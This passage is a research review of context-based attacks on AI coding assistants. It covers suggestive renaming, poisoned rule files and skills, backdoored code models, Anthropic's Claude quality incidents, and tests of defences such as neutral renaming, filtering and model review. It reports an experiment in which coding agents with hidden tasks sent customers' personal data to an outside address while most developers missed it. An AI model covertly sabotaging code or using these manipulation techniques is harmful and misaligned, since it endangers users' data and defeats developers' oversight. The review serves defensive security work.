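| Cursor, up to version 1.7 | A rule file, which tells the assistant how to work on the project | Commands run on the developer's machine if other settings are permissive | Yes |
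| Windsurf | A file name | The assistant leaks data | Yes |
| Public collections of agent skills | A skill file, which teaches an agent a task | Stolen passwords, backdoors, leaked data | Yes, in most malicious skills |

The entries for the four named products are disclosed vulnerabilities, which show that an attack was possible but not that anyone was attacked. The skills, by contrast, were available for download. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 of them and found critical security problems in 13.4 percent. Of the skills it confirmed as malicious, 91 percent combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

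These attacks aim to steal data or take control of a computer, not to make the assistant write worse code. Maloyan and Namiot's survey of 78 studies also deals mainly with explicit instructions. It lists corrupting an assistant's stored memory as a way to keep an attack going between sessions. Its clearest example without an instruction is XOXO, the renaming attack, which researchers themselves demonstrated on Copilot. Neither review describes a real attack in which instruction-free context lowered the quality of a model's work. But both are about prompt injection, so they might well have left such an attack out.

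OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the CrowdStrike findings as an incident because the flawed code exists. But CrowdStrike's researchers supplied the context, and the entry names no attacker or damaged system.

Attackers also have easier methods. When Liu and colleagues planted rule files containing explicit instructions, Cursor and Copilot carried out 41 to 84 percent of the attacks, depending on the type. The suggestive names in *NameTrap* worked 31.1 percent of the time, and even then they produced only a flaw that the attacker still had to find and exploit. An attacker who can plant either kind of file has little reason to use suggestive names unless avoiding detection matters more than the success rate.

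### Why few attacks would come to light

Prompt injection leaves a hidden instruction in the file, where investigators can find it. An attack through ordinary-looking context leaves a file that looks normal, so someone who notices that the model's output is missing a check has no particular reason to suspect the file. The absence of reports is therefore weaker evidence that this attack has not occurred than it would be for prompt injection.

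Suppose there have been N attacks, and each is recognised and reported with probability r. The chance of no reports is then (1 − r)^N. For 50 attacks, this is about 1 in 70,000 if the chance of recognising and reporting each one is 20 percent, but 61 percent if that chance is only 1 percent. In the latter case, someone who initially thought 50 attacks and no attacks equally likely should respond to the lack of reports by lowering the probability of the attacks only from 50 to 38 percent.

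These numbers are invented, but a lack of reports is still slight evidence that the attacks have not occurred. How strong that evidence is depends on how readily people notice that a model's work has got worse and trace the cause, which Anthropic has twice tested by accident.

### Claude's faults in 2025

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first, according to a condensed copy of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Two more bugs followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or syntax errors into code, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour,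 on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Users noticed the decline, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) credits their detailed reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The company began investigating in early September and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, a month after the error began. By then, about 30 percent of Claude Code users had received at least one answer from the wrong kind of server.

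Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the problem. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the bugs appeared. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

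The early stage would have been hard to detect with a test score. If 0.8 percent of requests go wrong, accuracy can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. A score of 80 percent on 500 test questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, so chance alone would usually move the score by more than the bug could. The company also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, though it later planned to.

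### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode the next spring involved context directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the tool to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. The company first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later, a bug made Claude discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Finally, the company added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter messages.

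The request for brevity resembles benign-seeming context more closely than any of the attacks above. It was an instruction, but not one to do harm, and a reviewer would see it as ordinary. Anthropic's staff accepted it after several weeks of testing in which no evaluation scores fell. The company later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the request hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, and it withdrew the request after four days.

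This is good evidence that harmless-looking context can lower the quality of a current commercial product without its makers noticing. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could do the same, because the line was in the system prompt, which outsiders can't normally edit, and the company reports a lower score on one test rather than exploitable flaws.

The bug that discarded reasoning had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms. When the company later had its own models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

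Users again noticed the problem before it showed up in tests. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By 16 April, people on several forums were comparing benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). Anthropic published its explanation a week later. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and felt that the company had dismissed their complaints.

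People discovered both problems because many of them used the same product and could compare their experiences. If an attack targeted one software project, only that project's developers would be able to notice it. The symptoms were also conspicuous, such as foreign characters and lost memory, whereas a program with a missing security check works normally. Anthropic could identify the causes because it had a record of every change and could undo the changes one by one.

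### Whether developers notice insecure code

Early research on people who program with AI examined whether the tools make their code less secure. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks, some with an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found little difference in security among 58 students writing in C. In a study of 25 participants, Asare and colleagues found that using Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder problems. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises these studies and reports a larger experiment, in which 159 freelance and other developers were asked to build a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini,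 the paid version, or no AI. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

These experiments concern ordinary mistakes. In an early study, Oh and colleagues examined whether people accept flaws that someone has caused on purpose. Their survey of 238 developers found that many used AI tools often but might overlook the risk of poisoning. They then gave programming tasks to 30 professionals, and those with a poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code.

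In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), Ryu, Chung and colleagues tested 21 people, mostly graduate students with formal security training, between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for a coding task that took about half an hour. The researchers used either hidden account settings or a malicious browser extension to insert two vulnerabilities into the code. Seven of the 8 people in the settings group and 10 of the 13 in the extension group submitted code with both vulnerabilities. That is 81 percent overall, though with so few participants the true rate could be anywhere from 58 to 95 percent.

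Only two people reported anything odd, and one of them submitted the vulnerable code anyway. The other submitted clean code but thought the strange text was left over from a previous participant's clipboard, so nobody recognised an attack. People who said they often considered that output might be malicious missed fewer vulnerabilities (r = −0.44, p = 0.04). However, the researchers examined several such correlations, and one could easily reach that level by chance.

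A larger experiment, *Coding With "Enemy"*, used much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each participant worked with one of four agents, all of which had a hidden second task. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 107 developers spent five hours building an online shop, and the hidden task was to send customers' personal data (invented for the experiment) to an outside address. When no other model was monitoring the agent, 83 of 88 sessions (94 percent) ended with the malicious code in the project.

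Most of these developers had some background in security, and 70 percent had more than three years of experience. Code that sends personal data to an unknown address is also visible to any reader and hard to excuse as a mistake. If people overlook such code, they will probably overlook a missing check even more often, although the experiment didn't test this.

Developers can use insecure suggestions even when no attacker has disguised them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues that gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers. Many trusted suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way of protecting passwords, though reminders about security reduced the use of insecure code. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and watched participants write code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. No participant mentioned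 security in their first request, including those who had just explained the relevant risk in the interview.

Even developers who know that security matters can miss flaws. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professionals who completed tasks with and without Copilot after being told that security would count. None produced a fully secure program in either condition, and many didn't realise their code was insecure. In a survey for *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81.1 percent of developers had noticed security problems in an assistant's suggested edits, but only 12.3 percent said they explicitly checked whether the edits were secure.

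A colleague's review could catch what the developer missed, but reviewers also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed changes to software projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for changes made with AI was about 8 points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46 percent for the others. This decline suggests less careful reading but doesn't prove it, since the code could have needed fewer comments.

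This evidence concerns whether people notice the flaw in the finished code. None of these experiments showed people a planted file, such as one with suggestive names, and asked whether anything looked wrong. There is good evidence that people miss the flaws, but the claim that they would also miss the planted context still rests on the attackers' judgement of what looks natural.

### How often AI-written code is insecure anyway

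A discovered flaw is easier to explain away if similar flaws are common. Published rates of such flaws vary widely, mainly because researchers choose different tasks and count different things.

| What the researchers examined | Share with a security flaw |
|---|---|
| 1,689 Copilot programs for 89 risky scenarios | about 40% |
| Copilot code in public GitHub projects, Python | 29.5% |
| Copilot code in public GitHub projects, JavaScript | 24.2% |
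| Working server programs in the BaxBench test | about 50% |
| Samples from various AI models, in tests by Wessling | 45% |
| 7,703 files on GitHub that their authors attributed to AI | 12.1% |

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) collects the first four figures and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) the other two. The high rates come mostly from tasks where security mistakes are easy to make. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) used 81 requests designed to expose particular weaknesses. Most of the code from all seven tools they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, had serious flaws. The 12.1 percent figure covers whatever code people published, and many of those files probably did nothing that affects security. It also counts only flaws that an automated tool could detect.

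Much of this evidence comes from old models. Wessling found that newer and larger models were no more secure, but none of these figures comes from the strongest models of late 2026. The BaxBench figure is the most relevant to the kind of task an attacker would choose, because it counts working programs that someone could exploit.

### What a single flaw proves

Suppose that a company finds a vulnerability in code written by an agent, and learns that an outside contributor had recently renamed variables in a file the agent read. Before finding the flaw, the company thought there was a 1 percent chance that the renaming was an attack. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

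odds after = odds before × P(flaw | attack) / P(flaw | no attack)

In experiments by Chang and colleagues, the flaw appeared on average in 31.1 percent of attempts with suggestive names and 11.8 percent with random names, so it is about 2.6 times as likely under attack. Seeing the flaw therefore gives the company very little evidence of an attack, since it raises the odds only from 1:99 to 2.6:99, a probability of about 2.6 percent.

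The answer depends on which innocent explanation is assumed. Random names represent a contributor who renamed things carelessly, and the neutral names in the same experiment represent one who renamed them sensibly. If nobody renamed anything, the rate for the original files applies, which could be anything up to about 26 percent, as calculated earlier. The table also includes an invented case in which the flaw is rare.

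| Flaw rate without an attack | How many times likelier under attack | Suspicion after one flaw, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (highest plausible rate for the original files) | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 11.8% (random names) | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 6.6% (neutral names) | 4.7 | 4.5% |
| 1% (invented) | 31 | 24% |

An attack is therefore easier to deny if it produces a common flaw. If half of all programs for a task are exploitable anyway, as in BaxBench, finding a flaw would only double the odds that an attack took place, even if the attack always worked. An attack that reliably produces a rare flaw is much harder to deny. The model that Tran and colleagues poisoned to produce cross-site scripting flaws did so in 95.2 percent of files with the trigger layout, compared with 0.3 percent for the original model. An investigator who knew both rates and put the chance of that attack at 1 percent would raise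 it to 76 percent after finding the flaw in one such file.

Repeated runs quickly weaken the attacker's protection. If the company found the flaw in 16 of 50 completions of the renamed file by the agent, its suspicion would rise from 1 percent to more than 90 percent. This calculation uses the flaw rates for suggestive and random names and treats the runs as independent. In practice, some files produce flaws more readily than others whatever their names, so the original version of the file would be a better comparison than an average rate.

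Most software projects use version control, which makes that comparison possible. It stores each edit with its date and the account that made it, so the company can restore the old names and see whether the flaws stop. The company can also check other projects for edits by the same account. If that contributor had renamed variables in three projects and the agent then wrote the flaw in all three, the odds would rise by a factor of 2.6³, or about 18, raising a 1 percent suspicion to 16 percent. An investigator also has to count the projects where nothing went wrong, because many flaws will follow a contributor's edits by chance if that person edits hundreds of projects.

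Records can also help with poisoned training data, if the developer has kept the data. The method in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces an insecure completion back to the training examples that caused it. In one set of tests against eight attacks, it wrongly flagged between 28 and 69 of 80,000 clean examples.

However, version control doesn't record everything the agent read. Search results, web pages and stored memories can change or disappear before anyone investigates, and without them the company can't run the comparison. Even a successful comparison proves only that the names caused the flaw, not that the contributor intended it. In *NameTrap*, random names also produced more flaws than neutral ones, so the contributor could still say that the names were just badly chosen.

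## Tests of defences that act on the context or the model

Because people so often accept flawed code, a developer might prefer to stop the attack earlier, by changing what the model reads or how it responds. Any such defence also makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that reads only the request is safe from attacks through other people's files, but it can't follow the project's conventions or call its functions. A useful test therefore measures both how many attacks a defence stops and how much it interferes with ordinary work.

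Context stripping means removing or rewriting parts of the context before the model uses them. A tool can select relevant passages, have a model rewrite the material, replace names with neutral ones, or limit which authors and sources the model reads. Most tests of these methods involved no attacker, because the researchers wanted to reduce computing costs or study how models understand code. As a result, the drawbacks of stripping are better documented than its ability to prevent attacks.

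### Filters that look for instructions or flaws

The usual defences against prompt injection separate instructions from data. In an instruction hierarchy, for example, developers train the model to rank its system prompt above the user's request, and both above anything in a file or search result. If a bug report contains an instruction to send private files to a stranger, the agent should treat it as information and not follow it.

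A renamed variable contains no instruction, so even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly has nothing to ignore. The developer also wants the agent to learn from the file. Chang and colleagues point out that following a project's conventions is normally good behaviour, and their *NameTrap* attack exploits it.

Scanning incoming files for weaknesses doesn't help either, because the renamed files don't contain the intended weakness yet. Chang and colleagues ran four static analysers and three language models, including GPT-5.4-mini in the role of a security reviewer, on both the renamed and the original files. None reported the intended weakness in any renamed file. The only report of an intended weakness seems to have come from one of the language models, about a single original file.

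The language models were asked whether the existing code was vulnerable, not whether its names might mislead the next programmer, so the result doesn't rule out a scanner that looks for suspicious names. Such a scanner would have to avoid flagging the many legitimate projects that use similar names. Chang and colleagues instead recommend scanning every change the agent makes, because the weakness is visible by then.

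### Selecting the relevant passages

In an analysis for *SWE-Pruner* (2026), reading accounted for 76.1 percent of one coding agent's tokens, and code from early steps stayed in the context and accumulated. This gives developers a financial reason to remove context the agent doesn't need.

A selection tool starts from a description of the information the agent currently needs, such as how the project opens a database connection. A separate model scores each token for relevance to that description and combines the scores line by line. The tool then passes the agent only the lines that reach a threshold. According to *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (2026), an earlier tool of this kind removed 23 to 38 percent of the tokens on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, and agents solved more of the tasks. It was weak on scattered lines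 that other code depends on, because it scored them by the same rule as long continuous passages.

These results suggest that selection can remove much irrelevant text without harming ordinary work. That would help against random documents, and perhaps against renamed functions in unrelated parts of a project. It would help much less against the stronger attacks, because relevant text isn't necessarily trustworthy. The lookalike passages in *Lost in the Noise* resembled the question, so a tool that measures relevance by similarity would tend to keep them. In *NameTrap*, the altered file is the one the developer has asked the agent to complete, so no selection tool could leave it out.

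Selection could also make code less secure. Yu and colleagues found that agents mostly searched for functional terms and seldom for security concepts. If the agent describes what it needs with the same bias, the tool may delete from the context an existing safety check that the model would otherwise have copied.

### Having a model rewrite the context

Another approach is to have a language model clean up the text. In System 2 Attention, a method Meta researchers published in 2023, the model first rewrites the prompt, leaving out irrelevant material. It then answers from the rewritten version without seeing the original.

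*Lost in the Noise* tested three newer methods, in which a model refines its prompt over several rounds, keeps notes in an external memory, or organises what it has learned into a playbook. They did little to improve accuracy when distractors were present. The methods removed only part of the irrelevant material and sometimes discarded information the task required. They also rely on language models, which the same distractors can mislead.

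Shortening code is especially harmful. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) compared full source code with condensed versions on 45 questions about 15 classes (self-contained units of a program).

| What the model received | Average tokens | Correct answers, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Full source code | 1,124 | 27 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 |
| Summary by a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters | 180 | 4 |
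| Function headings and their descriptions | 212 | 6 |

With either kind of summary, the model got 23 answers wrong that it had got right from the full code, and it corrected none of the answers it had got wrong. The much stronger summarising model did no better than the small one. The errors probably came from missing details, since a summary of about 170 tokens can't preserve everything in 1,100 tokens of code.

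A rewritten version can also pass the attacker's influence on to the next model. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave programs names taken from unrelated programs and asked older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, to summarise them. The summaries shifted towards what the names suggested but remained closer to what the code did. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from deliberately obscured code and kept plausible but wrong names. An assistant that reads such a summary instead of the file would inherit the error and could not check it against the original.

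### Replacing names with neutral ones

A simple program can replace the names in code without using a language model. It finds every function and variable defined in the code and renames them in order of appearance, for example to func0, var0 and var1. The code runs as before, but the new names are meaningless.

Against an attack that only changes names, this defence can be complete. Let b₀ be the original file, b the attacker's version and N the renaming program. If N replaces every name the attacker changed, then

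N(b) = N(b₀)

The model receives identical text in both cases, so the attack can't change the probability of a flaw, even if the attacker searches for better names.

Chang and colleagues used neutral names only as a control, which had a flaw rate of 6.6 percent, and nobody tested them as a defence. The equation suggests that neutral names would work as a defence, but it doesn't show that the remaining flaw rate would be low. That depends on how well the model writes code when the names carry no information.

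Shen and colleagues measured this drawback on short Python functions. They gave four models the beginning of each function, without a description of its purpose, and tested whether the completed function worked. The table gives the percentage that worked.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Names from another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
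| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Neutral names changed the results by between −4.3 and +3.2 points. Judging by the percentages, the set probably contained about 127 functions, so even the largest change amounts to only five or six functions and could be due to chance. Misleading names did far more harm. In one case, the researchers gave names about odd and even numbers to a function that calculates the average distance from the mean, and GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it with code that counted odd and even numbers.

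Neutral names reduced performance more in tasks where the model has to understand what code is for. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in judging whether a description matched a piece of code fell from 88.3 to 79.7 percent. The score of an OpenAI model that searches code by meaning fell by about 21 percent. An assistant should therefore search the project with the original names and replace them only in the results. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models given code without its original names describe it line by line instead of explaining its purpose. They also became worse at predicting what a program does when it runs, although the names don't affect how it runs.

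Shen and colleagues also tried telling models that the names might be wrong and asking them to mentally substitute neutral ones before summarising the code. This partly offset the harm from misleading names, but the summaries were still worse than when the researchers had replaced the names themselves. Replacing names with a simple program therefore seems safer than instructing the model to do it.

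In a real project, files share many names, so the program would have to rename them in every file and translate the model's answer back. If it skips shared names, the attacker can use those. In the demonstration by Štorek and colleagues, the renamed variable still misled Copilot from a different file. Names from outside libraries are even harder to replace, because the model needs them to know what the library does. Renaming also doesn't remove the meaning carried by comments and text strings. Štorek and colleagues consider neutral naming a possible defence but expect it to reduce quality significantly, and Shen and colleagues do not endorse it as a general safeguard.

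A similar method could hide details about a customer, such as a location in Tibet. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tested replacing named people, places and organisations with pseudonyms. Performance fell most on tasks that depend on retrieved documents, where the specific names matter, and the strongest models lost the most points. Code seldom depends on the customer's location, so performance may fall less on coding tasks, but the experiment doesn't show this.

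### Limiting context by author or source

An assistant could also read only files from approved authors or projects. This would keep out a stranger's tutorial or a copied repository, but it would not stop the attacker Štorek and colleagues describe, who already has permission to change the shared project. Excluding coworkers' code as well would remove the material that makes an assistant useful in a large project, along with safeguards such as the check that made the image-library code secure in the test by Yu and colleagues.

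Štorek and colleagues also discuss processing each source separately, so that one contributor's text can't influence how the model reads another's. They argue that this requires a much better understanding of how models combine information. They did not test it or any other limit on sources.

Information about sources could still help a company decide where to use a defence that makes some programs fail. Suppose that neutral naming makes one extra program in 100 fail, and that it fully stops an attack that would otherwise add a flaw to 24.5 percent of the affected programs. Using neutral naming on every request would prevent more flaws than it causes failures only if more than about 4 percent of requests were under attack. A hidden flaw usually does more damage than a visible failure, which lowers the threshold. But few companies face attacks on close to 4 percent of requests, so it would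 be better for them to rename only code from outside the company. The 1 percent failure rate is invented, and nobody has measured the actual rate for a current coding agent.

### Asking for secure code

The easiest defence to apply is an instruction in the request. Chang and colleagues told the agents to avoid writing code with known types of weakness, then repeated their test on all 30 combinations of agent and model. The average attack success rate fell from 22.3 to 19.2 percent, but the rate rose in 15 combinations, fell in 13 and stayed the same in two.

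Most of the average improvement came from two combinations, both using the OpenCode agent. Success fell from 75 to 30 percent with Gemma 4 31B and from 40 to 0 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both combinations had very few files. The average for the other 28 combinations fell only from 19.8 to 19.5 percent.

| Agent | Attack success without the reminder | Attack success with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
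| OpenCode | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Code | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 14.9% |

The reminder may fail because it doesn't contradict the names. If names throughout a file imply that someone has already checked the data, leaving out another check can seem consistent with writing secure code. A more specific reminder, such as to check all input whatever the names imply, might work better, but Chang and colleagues tested only the general one. They also didn't report its effect on the original files, so any improvement could come from fewer ordinary mistakes rather than resistance to the attack.

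### Training models against manipulation

Developers can instead try to change how the model responds to the context. In adversarial fine-tuning, they attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and retrain it. Štorek and colleagues tried this on three small models that judge whether a C function contains a vulnerability. The table gives the success rate of their search for harmful new names and the average number of queries it needed.

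| Model | Success before | Success after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 87.4% | 177 | 444 |

Two of the models became easier to attack, which the researchers say may be random variation. Most attacks on the third still succeeded. But these models date from 2020 to 2023, wrote no code in this test, and were right only about 62 percent of the time before the attack. A model that is wrong this often probably has little basis for many of its correct answers, so a small change can easily reverse them. The result is therefore weak evidence about large models that write code.

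Zhang and colleagues had more success with distracting tasks. They inserted puzzles and instructions into ordinary prompts and collected answers from several larger models. They then trained smaller models, first with supervised training on about 5,100 good answers and then with preference training on 1,500 pairs, which taught the models to favour a good answer over a distracted one. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen-3-8B in percent, averaged over the kinds of distracting task.

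| Test | No distraction, before training | Distracted, before training | Distracted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84.0 | 4.5 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics | 94.4 | 28.3 | 76.0 |
| Following instructions | 85.0 | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| Using tools | 55.6 | 31.5 | 51.1 |
| Judging other models' answers | 71.2 | 5.8 | 57.3 |

The training recovered between two thirds and four fifths of the lost accuracy on four tests, but only a fifth on instruction following. Nearly all of the gain came from the supervised stage. Preference training alone left the general-knowledge score at 4.9 percent, which the paper's conclusion gives as the starting point. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved by only 9 points on the general-knowledge test.

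Every distracting task contained an instruction, so the models may have learned just to ignore such instructions. That would not protect them against a suggestive name.

The distractors in *Lost in the Noise* contained no such instruction, so its training results are more relevant. One method rewarded a model for each correct final answer, and a second added a reward for finding the right evidence. For the second reward, the model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked section of its reasoning, which another model checked against a reference. The table gives ordinary averages of the 11 test scores with lookalike passages present.

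| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| A special prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised training | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reward for correct answers and evidence | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

The combined reward worked best for all three models, but the evidence reward contributed only 1.9 to 2.7 points of the gain. The largest model, the closest to those in commercial use, improved by just 2.4 points in total. The paper reports that scores also rose without distractors, so part of the improvement may come from greater general ability.

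Supervised training sharply lowered two models' scores. *Lost in the Noise* attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier skills. The choice of training examples may also matter, since supervised training produced most of the gain for Zhang and colleagues, who filtered their examples heavily.

### Whether the training carries over

A defence that works only against manipulations used in training is of limited use. Zhang and colleagues used the same five kinds of distracting task for training and testing. *Lost in the Noise* took its training and test material from different sources, but both sets contained random documents, conversations and lookalike passages.

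Shen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they trained models on code with neutral names and tested them on code with misleading ones. They scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written description. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B originally scored 22.2 with normal names and 12.3 with misleading names. After training on neutral names, it scored 20.7 and 16.0. It thus regained a little over a third of the points lost to misleading names, but its score on normal code fell by 1.5 points. When half of the training examples kept their original names, the score on normal code fell by only 0.9 points, but the model regained less than a tenth of the points lost to misleading names. The protection carried over only partly to a new manipulation, and this was a very small model writing one-sentence summaries.

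The tests also differ in what they allow the attacker to do. Štorek and colleagues ran a new search against each retrained model, so the attacker could look for remaining weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues and *Lost in the Noise* measured average accuracy on text that nobody had adapted to the retrained model. A higher average is enough to protect users from accidental distraction, but it offers less protection from an attacker who can query the retrained model thousands of times, because the attacker needs only one edit that still works.

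### Tracing a flaw back to the context

A provenance record lists what an agent read, who wrote it and which change the agent made next. It gives investigators a list of files to examine and may deter an attacker who has a reputation to lose, but it doesn't itself prevent flaws. Chang and colleagues recommend recording which outside files influenced each edit. Štorek and colleagues warn that full logs would be expensive to keep, especially across many versions of a model. A log may also help little if the supplier withdraws the model before someone finds the flaw, because investigators can't run the request again.

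A log can show what the agent read, but finding out what influenced it takes an experiment. The simplest method, a form of context attribution, removes one file at a time and repeats the request:

influence of file i = P(flaw | all files) − P(flaw | all files except i)

Finding the responsible file can take many runs. An attacker's file might raise the flaw rate from 11.8 to 31.1 percent, the gap between random and suggestive names in *NameTrap*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, investigators would need about 67 runs of each version. Testing 20 files individually takes 21 versions, including the original, or about 1,400 runs. If only one file is responsible, investigators can instead remove half of the remaining suspect files at a time and finish in about 400 runs.

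Fragile prompts are a greater difficulty. In experiments by Štorek and colleagues, one new name could make the model fail at a program it had previously written correctly. Removing an innocent file from such a prompt might restore the missing check as easily as removing the attacker's. The comparison would then show that several files influenced the result, but not which one the attacker had altered.

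## Tests of defences that check the output

A check on the finished code only has to find the flaw, not the attacker's file, so it can also catch ordinary mistakes and flaws from a poisoned model. But many of the flaws in the experiments above are omissions. In the greeting function from the web-page example, every line is correct, and a reviewer has to notice that a line is missing.

### Functional tests

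Functional tests catch crashes and wrong results, but they detect a missing safeguard only if a test includes the kind of input the safeguard handles.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how much such tests miss when there is no attacker. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one. Six agents then had to write the missing code again in three separate tasks, as a function, as whole files and as a large part of the project. The descriptions of these 450 tasks never mentioned security. The researchers graded each attempt with hidden functional tests and simulated attacks.

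The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. But they wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks in only 16.4 to 25.1 percent of the tasks, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. About two thirds or more of each agent's working programs were therefore insecure. The researchers favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, so the share of insecure programs should be lower for ordinary code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a similar result on its own tasks, where more than 70 percent of the functionally correct code had exploitable vulnerabilities.

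Developers can add security tests that imitate an attacker. A test that enters a script as the visitor's name would expose the missing conversion every time. But someone has to think of that attack first, and good security tests are hard to write. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues found that many tests in an existing collection checked the program's text instead of its behaviour, so a program could sometimes pass just by including certain comments. They rewrote the tests they took from that collection.

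### Static analysers

A static analyser can detect some omitted safeguards. One method, taint analysis, follows data from an outside source, such as a web request, to a risky operation and reports any route without a safeguard. In one example, Morkonda and colleagues asked Gemini and IBM's watsonx for a program that sends an image to a visitor. Gemini's version opened whatever file was named in the request, and the static analyser CodeQL reported the weakness. The watsonx version used a library function that keeps requests inside the image folder, and CodeQL did not report that weakness.

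The method works less well when the safeguard is a rule specific to the application. For example, an analyser can't tell that an administrator's page is wrongly open to every visitor unless it knows who is supposed to have access. Morkonda and colleagues looked for twelve types of weakness, and CodeQL's queries found no instances of six of them, including missing authentication and SQL injection. Three of the six had no query at all, and the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for all six instead. Yet CodeQL did find SQL injection in the poisoned models' code in *Poison with Style*. A clean report may therefore mean only that the available queries didn't suit the code.

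An analyser that looks only for the presence of a safeguard could accept a faulty one. In the XOXO experiments, for example, GPT-4.1's altered function checked web addresses, but too loosely.

### Review by another model

A language model can compare a program with what similar programs usually contain, so it may notice a missing rule that no query describes. The agents tested by Sun and colleagues identified 69.9 percent of the vulnerabilities in their own code when asked to review it. If a reviewer caught the same share of the flaws that suggestive names caused in *NameTrap*, the rate of undetected flaws would fall from 31.1 to 9.4 percent.

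That estimate is probably too high. Sun and colleagues asked the question only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100 percent. The result doesn't show how often the agents would report faults in sound code.

Repairing a flaw is also harder than identifying it. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on finding and repairing vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and the best combination of model and agent software fully succeeded in 28.3 percent of runs. A developer who lets an agent correct its own code would still need to test the correction.

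The choice of reviewer matters because a model tends to approve mistakes that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the standard for judging other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. A reviewer from a different company therefore seems preferable, although the experiments did not involve code.

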